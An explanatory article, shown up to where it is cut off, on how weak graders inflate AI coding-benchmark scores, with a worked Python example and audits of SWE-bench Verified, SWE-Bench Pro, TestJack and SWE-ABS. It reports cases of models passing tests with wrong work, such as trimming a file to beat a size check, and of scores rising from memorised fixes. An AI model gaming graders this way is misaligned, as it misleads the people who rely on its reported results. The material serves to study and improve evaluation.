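# How optimizing against a weak grader raises scores without improving the capability

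## What a grader measures, and how a score can rise without the capability

A grader is whatever turns a piece of work into a score. For an AI system, it may be a suite of software tests, a program that compares answers with a key, a rubric, or the judgment of a person or a second model. Developers use the scores to decide which model to release and whether a recent change helped, and buyers use them to decide what to rely on. Both want to know whether the system has some capability, such as repairing software or answering customers correctly. The score is a proxy for that capability, which is harder to measure directly. When people or algorithms try to raise the score, it can rise without the capability improving, because a higher score may reflect either better work or work that merely suits the grader better.

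### From capability to score

Measuring a capability with a score takes several steps, and each can fail on its own. Someone chooses tasks to represent the capability. The system attempts them, a grader passes or fails each attempt, and someone combines the results into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who build such tests, calls each attempt a trial and sorts graders into code, models and humans.

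The problem can start with the choice of tasks. In Anthropic's example, a team that tests only whether an assistant searches the web when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's test set for Claude therefore also included questions the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Even a perfectly accurate grader would not have fixed a one-sided set, because it could judge every answer correctly and the set would still not test for unnecessary searches.

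A grader can also check the wrong evidence. A flight-booking agent may tell a customer that the booking succeeded, but the customer has a seat only if the reservation is in the database. A grader that checks only the conversation will pass agents that booked nothing.

Perhaps more often, the grader measures the right thing but checks too little of it. Most coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of programming tasks, count a task as solved if the program passes a fixed list of tests. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 attempts by leading models that had passed the tests of five such benchmarks, and found that 1,545 (34.4%) broke a requirement of the task. Tests can also require something the instructions leave out. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look for it in one particular folder, an agent can follow the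 instructions and still fail. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks, found this problem.

Even when a grader judges every attempt correctly, the score depends on how the results are combined. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time and in all three about 42% of the time. Both figures are correct, but the 75% rate is more useful to a customer who gets one attempt.

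### A function that reads durations

A small programming task shows how a grader can check less than the task requires. The task is to write a function that converts durations such as "1h30m" into minutes and raises an error on malformed input. The grader passes a program only if it returns 90 for "1h30m", 45 for "45m", and 120 for "2h". All three inputs are valid, so the grader tests only what programmers call the happy path and doesn't check whether the program rejects malformed input.

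This Python program passes:

```python
import re

def to_minutes(text):
    hours = re.search(r"(\d+)h", text)
    minutes = re.search(r"(\d+)m", text)
    total = 0
    if hours:
        total += 60 * int(hours.group(1))
    if minutes:
        total += int(minutes.group(1))
    return total
```

The program looks anywhere in the text for a number directly before an "h" and a number directly before an "m", and adds up what it finds. It doesn't reject malformed input. It returns 0 for "soon" and 60 for "1h30", dropping the half hour. For "1.5h" it returns 300, because the search skips the "1." and matches "5h". A timesheet using this function would record an hour and a half of work as five hours.

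A more careful program checks the whole text against a pattern before it computes anything, but its author forgot that a duration may have no minutes. It correctly rejects "soon", "1h30" and "1.5h", but it also rejects "2h", which is valid, so it deserves to fail the third test. A developer who replaced it with the careless program would see the result go from fail to pass, even though the code could no longer catch bad input.

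How much this matters depends on where the function's input comes from. If it comes from a menu that can produce only well-formed durations, the careless program may do everything its users need, and the three tests are a reasonable measure of it. If people type the durations by hand, the function must also handle malformed input, which the tests don't check. Whether a grader is weak therefore depends on how the score will be used.

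### Wrong verdicts, and two kinds of error

The true score is the score that an error-free grader would give. Real graders miss it because of false passes, where the grader accepts wrong or incomplete work, like the program above, and false fails, where it rejects correct work.

False fails can distort a score just as much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the computations behind published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that randomness in some tasks made an exact match impossible. After these faults were fixed and Anthropic ran the model with less restrictive software around it, the score was 95%. Some of the 53-point gain may be due to the software change, but anyone who took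 the 42% at face value would still have badly underrated the model.

The two kinds of wrong verdict can also cancel out. Suppose 50 of 100 programs are right, and the grader rejects 10 of the right ones and accepts 10 of the wrong ones. The score is 50%, which matches the true score even though one verdict in five is wrong. The errors balance only by chance in this batch. If developers then favour programs that resemble the 10 wrong ones the grader accepted, the score will rise without a matching rise in the true score.

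That possibility depends on whether the grader's errors are noise or bias. Noise is grading error that is random apart from its dependence on whether the work is right. For example, the machine that runs the tests may sometimes be so busy that a correct program runs out of time. This is equally likely for any correct program, however it was written, so over many runs it lowers every system's score by about the same proportion, and the better system still scores higher.

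Bias is grading error that depends on some property of the work. The three duration tests pass every program that handles valid input but omits the check on bad input, no matter how many such programs are graded. Bias can also penalise good behaviour. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found faulty tasks in one of its own benchmarks. The instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions therefore scored lower than models that ignored the stated goal. Repeating those trials would have produced the same unfairness.

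### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about scores that become goals is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who served as chief adviser to the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks began to fight inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a recollection that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart says the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. McIntyre (2000), in a short note on the law's origins, repeats a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of asset. Presumably, when the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, money moves into another kind that they are not counting.

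In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that an observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first to mention Goodhart's law. He meant the remark as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

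The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, in a paper on evaluating social programmes (later reprinted in a journal as Campbell, 2011). Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note that he arguably has the better claim to priority. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it is to distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

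One of Campbell's cases resembles the grading of AI systems. In Texarkana, schools hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value once scores became the goal of the teaching. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

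Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart or Campbell, and appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article on the official scrutiny of British universities. McIntyre traces her restatement to earlier work by Keith Hoskin.

Strathern's version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it makes a stronger claim. Goodhart described a tendency, and it has clear exceptions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest one. If a grader adds the same constant to the true quality of every piece of work, each score is wrong but the work is still ranked correctly. The highest-scoring work is therefore the best, however many candidates there are.

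Noise is a less clear-cut exception. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a proxy that equals the goal plus random error. Work with a very high score probably benefited from luck as well as quality, so its quality tends to be lower than its score, though still higher than that of work chosen at random. If quality and luck follow bell curves with the same spread, work that scores ten points above the mean is, on average, five points above the mean in quality.

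The other mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe do more damage. Selection can reach extreme cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Someone can raise the proxy without advancing the goal, as a teacher does by altering marks. People with their own aims can also respond to the measure, as the Texarkana contractors did. Campbell pointed to the American census and the cost-of-living index as indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion, and urged researchers to study how the institutions behind them worked.

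So a grader's errors are a reason to throw out a score only if they favour work that a person or an algorithm can produce more easily than good work.

### Where the pressure comes from

Optimization pressure is how hard outputs, prompts, systems or model weights are pushed towards a higher score. Picking among outputs seems the mildest form. For example, a developer asks a model for twenty versions of the duration function and keeps one that passes the tests. The model stays the same, and the grader affects only which version the developer delivers.

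Developers also compare several models, or rewrite the standing instructions that a model receives with every request, and keep whichever arrangement scores best. Wahi describes a working product in which a model's explanations had to satisfy a judge. A revised prompt raised the share that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had led the model to adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change. This is one case and not a controlled experiment, but it is a clear example of a score rising without the capability improving.

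Training goes further by changing the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A habit such as leaving out the check for bad input can then carry over into later work.

All of these methods can exploit the grader's flaw without anyone noticing it because, as Wahi points out, keeping what scores well is enough. According to Wahi, a more powerful method does not always do more harm. It may change a system a great deal in directions where the grader happens to be accurate, while a small change to a prompt may be enough to exploit a flaw.

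A faulty program can also pass without any attempt to cheat. Yao and colleagues give two cases, and in one of them the error looks like an ordinary oversight. The program had to assign new values to selected positions in an array, and it wrote them one at a time into the original. When the new values come from the same array, the program overwrites some of them before it has read them. It passed the official tests because they only used new values from separate lists.

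In the other case, the tests checked that a compressed file was smaller than a reference file. The model's program cut bytes off the end of a valid file until it was short enough, and the result was no longer a compressed file. That code is hard to read as an attempt at the task, but it also passed the tests without changing them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts tampering with the grading machinery in a separate class.

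The oversight and the trick both give someone reading the score a false pass, even though the grader worked as intended. Both can also be fixed by adding a test. A test that decompresses the file would have caught the trimming, and one that assigns an array to its own reversal would have caught the overwriting.

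## Compare what the task asks with what the grader checks

Both of those programs passed because a test was missing. Anyone who can read the task and the tests can look for missing tests before scoring any system, so comparing the two is the first step in checking a score. A reviewer can split the task into separate requirements and note which test, if any, covers each one, then list any tests for things the task never asked for. The last step is to run the grader on an empty submission, which should fail, and on the reference solution (the known correct answer supplied with the task), which should pass.

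### The duration function, row by row

The table compares each requirement of the duration task, including the requirement to give an error on malformed input, with the grader's three tests. The last column shows what the careless program does.

| Requirement | In the task? | Check in the grader | Careless program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert hours and minutes together | Stated, by example | "1h30m" gives 90 | Correct |
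| Convert minutes alone | Implied | "45m" gives 45 | Correct |
| Convert hours alone | Implied | "2h" gives 120 | Correct |
| Raise an error on text with no duration in it | Stated | None | Returns 0 for "soon" |
| Raise an error on a number without a unit | Implied | None | Returns 60 for "1h30" |
| Raise an error on a decimal | Implied | None | Returns 300 for "1.5h" |
| Accept or reject a space | Unclear | None | Returns 90 for "1h 30m" |

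Half of the six clear requirements have no check, though the exact fraction means little because a reader could split "malformed input" into two cases or twenty. The last row is a fault in the task, which leaves unclear whether "1h 30m" is malformed. A test that settled the question either way would reject some reasonable programs. Each test the grader does have matches a requirement.

An empty submission, here a function that returns nothing, fails all three tests. This reference solution passes them, and also raises an error for "soon", "1h30" and "1.5h":

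```python
import re

def to_minutes(text):
    match = re.fullmatch(r"(?:(\d+)h)?(?:(\d+)m)?", text)
    if not text or match is None:
        raise ValueError(text)
    return 60 * int(match.group(1) or 0) + int(match.group(2) or 0)
```

Adding the missing test can give marks to a system that did nothing. Suppose the system starts from a file in which the function raises Python's `NotImplementedError` until someone writes it, and the developer adds a test that passes if the input "soon" raises an error. The unchanged file passes that test because any error will do. The test is still worth having, since the careless program returns 0 and fails it, but a grader that awards marks test by test would give the unchanged file one mark in four.

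It is better to name the expected error in the task and then test for it than to tighten the test alone. If the developer changed only the test, to require the `ValueError` that the reference solution raises, the grader would reject a correct program that raises a different error, even though the task allows it.

Many collections of coding tasks rely on the empty and reference runs alone. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these runs show that a solution can pass, but not that every correct solution will pass or that only correct ones will.

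The result can also depend on the machine. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a system repairs a Python project by submitting a patch, a change to existing code. Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks because an empty patch passes them. The research group Epoch AI describes how it runs the benchmark in *SWE-bench Verified*. It excludes 16 tasks that don't work reliably on its computers, for example because a test needs network access. It also says that the reported scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 covered 477 and 489 tasks, respectively. Comparing two scores therefore requires knowing which tasks each one covers.

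### Tested, required and incidental behaviour

Yao and colleagues express the same comparison with sets. Take a behaviour to be a single fact about a program, such as returning 120 for "2h". Let B(T) be the behaviours that the tests check, B(P) those that the task description, or prompt, requires, and B(G) those of the reference solution, or ground truth. In a well-formed task, each set lies inside the next:

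B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

A pass guarantees correct behaviour only within B(T), the behaviour the tests check. The task also requires behaviour that is in B(P) but outside B(T), such as the error for "soon". False passes come from solutions that get this untested behaviour wrong.

Behaviour in B(G) but outside B(P) is incidental. For example, whoever wrote the reference solution had to raise some kind of error and happened to choose `ValueError`. A submission can differ on such points and still be correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' own, some by changing a different part of the code.

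The nesting can fail in three ways. First, the tests may check something the task doesn't require, so they can reject correct work. Second, the task may require something the reference solution doesn't do. A developer who writes a test for that requirement will see the reference solution fail and may wrongly discard the test. Third, the tests may contradict the reference solution. Running the reference solution exposes only the third fault, and reading the task reveals the other two.

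Implied requirements are the hardest to classify. Yao and colleagues treat a requirement as explicit if the task description states it. For the rest, they count a model as skipping a requirement if most of its passing attempts at the task fail a test for it. If more than half of the models skip it, they attribute the omission to the description and don't count it against any attempt.

One of their examples is a program that must write its output to the file the user names after a colon, as in "csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv". The description didn't mention file names that contain a colon. The reference solution handles them, but many attempts don't.

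Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can excuse a real failure. Models may all misread a clear requirement in the same way, or skip it because untested work earns no credit. A team that writes its own tasks can fix this more simply by writing the requirement down. Even then, the standard is only the written task, and METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would turn down many patches that pass the tests.

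### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2026 OpenAI made this comparison for two of the most widely used coding benchmarks. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to fix each problem without seeing the tests, which come from the project developers' own fix. Some tests fail before that fix and pass after it, while others pass both before and after and check for damage to the rest of the program.

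Those developers wrote their tests to check one fix, and such tests can easily reject a different one. OpenAI knew this in 2024, when it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

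OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task is to make a diagram tool in the Pylint project read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the original fix but not in the task description. A working solution that uses another name fails at the import.

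In a further 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task comes from a change that fixed three problems in SymPy, a mathematics library. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 82 of them flawed. That is 59.4% of the audited tasks but 16.4% of the benchmark, and press reports often wrongly give the first figure as the share for the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher than 16.4% because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, but there is no reason to expect the same rate among them. o3 solved those tasks consistently, which would be hard to do if the tests rejected most correct work, unless o3 had memorized the original fixes.

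The choice of tasks also limited which faults the engineers could find. They sampled tasks that models had failed, so they could find tests that were too strict. Most tasks with lax tests would be among the 362 that nobody audited, because lax tests let models pass. The audit is good evidence that strict tests were holding scores down on the hard tasks, but it tells us almost nothing about how often wrong work passes.

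An unstated requirement also hurts some models less than others, because it favours those that remember the answer. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling in its written reasoning that it had appeared around Django 4.1 or 4.2. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory. A model can therefore score higher on such tasks because it saw more of a project's history during training, without being any better at repairing software.

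### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. Scale Labs, which publishes it, lists 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. Each task comes with a written list of requirements, meant to show the model what the hidden tests will check. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited those tasks as well.

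OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks after comparing the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Those 286 tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks being marked as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

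Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages are shares of the whole public set. They don't count any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

The engineers and the agent pipeline disagreed most over tests that check too little. The engineers most often named this as the fault in 9.4% of the public tasks (about 69), and the pipeline did so in 4.1% (about 30). Perhaps a missing test is harder to notice because a model's attempt still passes. OpenAI concludes that the pipeline labelled tasks conservatively.

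An outsider had already complained of lax tests the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, with analysis by Claude. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires that people can register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks this requirement.

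Another task comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and their tests expected the wrong answer. A program passes only if it answers "false" when asked whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. The reference solution must make the same mistake to pass, so running it against the tests doesn't reveal the error.

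The post also criticises the added requirements, which often go far beyond what the tests check. Writing down what a strict test expects brings that test inside B(P), so it no longer rejects correct work. But every further requirement without a test widens the gap between B(P) and B(T) and gives an attempt another way to pass while being wrong. The post rests on one person's work with an AI model, so its counts may be unreliable. Still, its random sample could reveal lax tests that a search among failures would miss.

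Outsiders can't use either of OpenAI's audits to correct an old score because, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI published its findings but not the verdict on each task. Anyone with those verdicts could exclude the broken tasks and recalculate a model's score. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with its audit results, a list of the unstated requirements that the tests depend on, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

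### Repairing the tasks

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the public tasks. They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. In the notation above, this requires B(T) = B(P), a far stricter standard than passing the empty and reference runs.

They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. In total, 480 tasks (66%) needed to be repaired or discarded. The table counts each task once, under its main fault.

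| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or its environment decides the result regardless of the solution | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something that the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| The tests miss part of the change, or check incidental details instead of behaviour | 1 | 33 |
| The instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
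| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 66% does not measure how many tasks gave wrong verdicts. 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files, often so that the grader ran just the relevant tests instead of the whole project's tests. That prevents some crashes and timeouts, but many of these graders may already have been grading most solutions correctly.

A task involving a scanner called Vuls has a typical unstated requirement. The program must list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, it should use the name of the application's folder, so two of the AI systems reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", because the reference solution removes the ending. After Dan and colleagues added this detail to the instructions, all five systems they tried solved the task, which none had solved before.

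The engineers never altered a test to suit the instructions. That rule works well for a task like the Vuls one, but it doesn't help when the tests check too little. The engineers didn't write new tests, so they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks in that row. One of these, again from Flipt, was to build a cache, which stores data for quick retrieval. The tests checked only how the code handles errors, so a storage function that does nothing passes, as does a retrieval function that always reports finding nothing. The duration tests have the opposite gap, since they check only cases where nothing goes wrong.

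To check a revised instruction, Dan and colleagues gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. The engineer wrote a solution from the text alone, and the revision went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check is a good way to find unstated requirements, because people who know the reference solution tend to read its details into the text. It can't find lax tests, since a competent engineer's solution will pass those too.

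The project took 23 engineers 404 hours, and part of that time went to false alarms. AI audits had flagged 200 tasks, and the engineers rejected the complaint for 45 of them, most often a complaint that the instructions gave away the solution. An AI model's list of suspected faults is therefore a useful place to start, but someone still has to check it.

Dan and colleagues report that, on the finished set, every reference solution passes and every empty patch fails. But Zhang and colleagues saw four of the reference solutions fail in their own setup, which is another reason to repeat both runs on the machines that will produce the score.

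### When the grader hides capability

After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%). The weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%, and every task was solved by at least one system. Flaws in the tasks had caused many of the earlier failures, so the best systems' old scores were too low, much like Opus 4.5's first CORE-Bench score.

The rise from 80.3% to 99.4% doesn't measure how much the repairs contributed, because the models are also newer and 89 tasks have been removed. Individual tasks give better evidence. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks whose instructions had been repaired. Before the repairs, every system they had tried failed 18 of them, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

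Faults in the grading software had also lowered scores. One Flipt task required a change to the program's settings, and every correct patch also updated a file of test data. The old grader couldn't install its own version of that file, so it marked the patch as failed. Across Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, such conflicts caused 44 runs to fail on the old version and none on the new one.

The new scores may be too high for some systems. Dan and colleagues found some of the faults by studying where Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 failed, and then scored those same models on the repaired tasks. Faults that blocked either model were therefore more likely to be repaired than faults that blocked only other models. The models may also have memorized the fixes, which are public. Dan and colleagues warn against treating small score differences among the top systems as differences in capability.

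Grading the same work with both the old and the repaired tests shows the effect of a repair more clearly, because only the tests change. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, does this with patches from Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, the old tests required the program to convert a piece of text from one internal format to another, and also required other exact values. Removing those requirements allowed three previously failing patches to pass. In another task, the old tests checked only some of the kinds of failure named in the problem statement. Adding the rest caused a previously passing patch to fail.

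Strict tests matter most for tasks a system never solves. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two AI models compared each test with its task. A test counted as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the task description. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had a faulty test.

They then had a small model attempt each of 512 sampled tasks eight times. Among the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. These shares may be somewhat high, because when two of the researchers examined 45 of the suspect tests without knowing the verdicts, they agreed in only 33 cases that the task had left the tested point open. Counting only verdicts that both AI models upheld lowers the shares to 68% and 13% but makes the contrast sharper.

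In one case, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence stating the missing requirement, and the small model went from no successes in eight attempts to seven, so it could already write the code. When a system fails the same task every time, it is worth reading the tests before deciding that the system can't do the work.

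## Count how often wrong work passes

A reviewer can find an untested requirement by reading the tests. To find out how much work passed despite getting that requirement wrong, the reviewer has to test the passing work on it and count the failures. There may be none. If every submitted duration function rejected malformed input, for example, the missing test would not have changed any score.

### The procedure

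The reviewer collects work that passed the grader, writes new tests from the stated requirements, and discards any test that the reference solution fails. The reviewer then runs the remaining tests on the collected work. Any work that fails at least one of these tests is a false pass.

Here are three tests that someone might write for the careless duration program:

| New test | Does the task require it? | Reference solution | Careless program |
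|---|---|---|---|
| "soon" raises an error | Yes | Passes | Fails (returns 0) |
| "1h 30m" raises an error | Unclear | Passes | Fails (returns 90) |
| "1h90m" raises an error | No | Fails (returns 150) | Fails (returns 150) |

Only the "soon" test shows a false pass. Whoever wrote the "1h90m" test assumed that minutes must stay below 60, which the task doesn't require. People and models often get expected results wrong when they write tests, and running the reference solution is an easy way to catch many of these mistakes.

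Running the tests against the reference solution doesn't catch every unfair test. The reference solution happens to reject the space in "1h 30m", so a test that requires this passes the check. The task doesn't say whether the space is allowed, so counting that test would penalise the careless program unfairly. The reviewer therefore also has to check each test against the task description.

The reference check can also throw out a good test, as it would in the Flipt task with the reversed operator, so some false passes may go uncounted.

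Work that passes the new tests may still be wrong, because the new tests are also incomplete. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an older tool that found inputs revealing errors in 39 of 79 suspect patches and left the other 40 undecided.

### Differing from the reference is not the same as being wrong

The easiest way to get many new tests is to run two programs on the same inputs and compare the results, which programmers call differential testing. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) used this method to strengthen HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. Its tool, EvalPlus, created new inputs with a language model and by altering existing inputs, then ran the reference solutions to get the expected outputs. The larger test set caught a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. A selection 47 times smaller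 worked about as well, so the choice of tests mattered more than their number.

This works well for short functions, where the correct output is usually clear, but a patch to a large project can differ from the reference in many acceptable ways.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches that three systems wrote for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When they first ran all of each project's existing tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. This check is a good first step because it needs no new tests and little judgment.

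They then built a tool, PatchDiff, that uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand, judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. A patch may differ on an input whose correct result nobody has specified, or in something the reference does incidentally.

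One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the mathematics library. In one mode, creating an ordinary point failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The reference patch corrected the faulty check, but the wrong patch skipped the check in that mode. This removed the error, but it also let the library accept points that had imaginary coordinates.

### TestJack: passing attempts on five benchmarks

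Yao and colleagues designed TestJack, published in October 2026, to separate such errors from harmless differences. An AI agent running GPT-5.5 audits one passing attempt at a time. It sets up three copies of the project, one with the attempt's code, one with the reference solution, and one left unchanged. If an official test passes on the unchanged copy, passing that test is no evidence that the attempt solved the problem.

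The agent lists the task's requirements, looks for new code that the official tests never run, and writes a test for each fault it suspects. Each test must fail on the attempt and pass on the reference. A second agent then compares the test with the task description alone and rejects it if it checks for something the description doesn't require. TestJack refutes an attempt only if the attempt fails a test that this second agent has accepted.

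Yao and colleagues applied the audit to every passing attempt in their collection, which came from Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
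| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the passing attempts and 80% of the refuted ones. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks.

DeepSWE wrote its 113 tasks and their tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks inherit from existing projects. Its share of refuted attempts is still almost six times that of SWE-bench Verified. This may be because its longer tasks contain more requirements to get wrong. The attempts also came from different models, since Yao and colleagues used only GPT-5.6 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

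The lower scores come from subtracting the refuted attempts from the passes:

(4,487 − 1,545) / 8,862 = 33.2%

This is not the true score, because the audit did not cover the 4,375 attempts that failed. Some of those were probably correct, especially on SWE-Bench Pro, because Yao and colleagues used the original version, in which many tasks have tests for requirements missing from the instructions.

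Some of the refuted attempts left out a whole part of the task. One SWE-Bench Pro task was to make Navidrome, a music server, record each album's image files. This needed a new database column, which the attempt never created. The official test checked only one of the six required behaviours, that a scan of the folder found a file called "cover.jpg". The project already had tests that fail without the column, but the benchmark didn't run them.

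In another case, a program for the Open Library website had to move readers' notes from one book record to another and report how many it could not move. The model's attempt reported one failure however many notes conflicted, and moved none of the others. The only official test for such notes had one conflict and nothing else to move. Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent, partly because the task description mentions "one failure" in its example.

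A DeepSWE task shows why it helps to read the attempts before writing tests. The task was to add a new cookie store to a web library, and 42 attempts passed the official tests. Tests based on the description alone refuted 11 of them. The agent then audited three of the remaining attempts, and the tests it wrote for their faults refuted 13 more. When copying cookies from an older store, one of the three lost the setting that keeps a cookie off unencrypted connections. The official tests checked the copying and the setting only separately.

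### SWE-ABS: a leaderboard with stronger tests

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for each task once, then ran the same strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025.

GPT-5 first wrote tests that run the code affected by each fix. A test can run a line without checking its result, so the model also wrote subtly wrong versions of the reference solution that still passed, then added tests to catch them. For example, one astronomy file format marks missing values with "NO", in any mix of upper and lower case. A wrong version that recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No" passed the original tests.

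The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.78%), spread across 251 of the 500 tasks. The agents' scores fell by 14.56 points on average, and all 30 agents changed rank. The table shows five of them.

| Agent | Original score | With stronger tests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 |
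| TRAE, June 2025 version | 75.2% | 58.0% | 7 → 18 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8 → 2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 20 → 11 |

The original scores of all 30 agents were within 8.4 points of each other, so fairly small differences in how much each score dropped were enough to reorder them. Yu and colleagues also rescored 29 models in a simpler setup, where original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%. The leader stayed first and no model moved more than three places. The weak tests had inflated these scores too, but the scores still separated strong models from weak ones.

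Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches by hand. They classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. Most of the rest mishandled a type of data or an edge case. In one logic error, a button in Django's administration pages should have required permission to add records instead of permission to change them. The patch required both, so it hid the button from people who could add records but not change them. The original tests didn't include a user with those permissions.

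### Rajan: what the tests would accept

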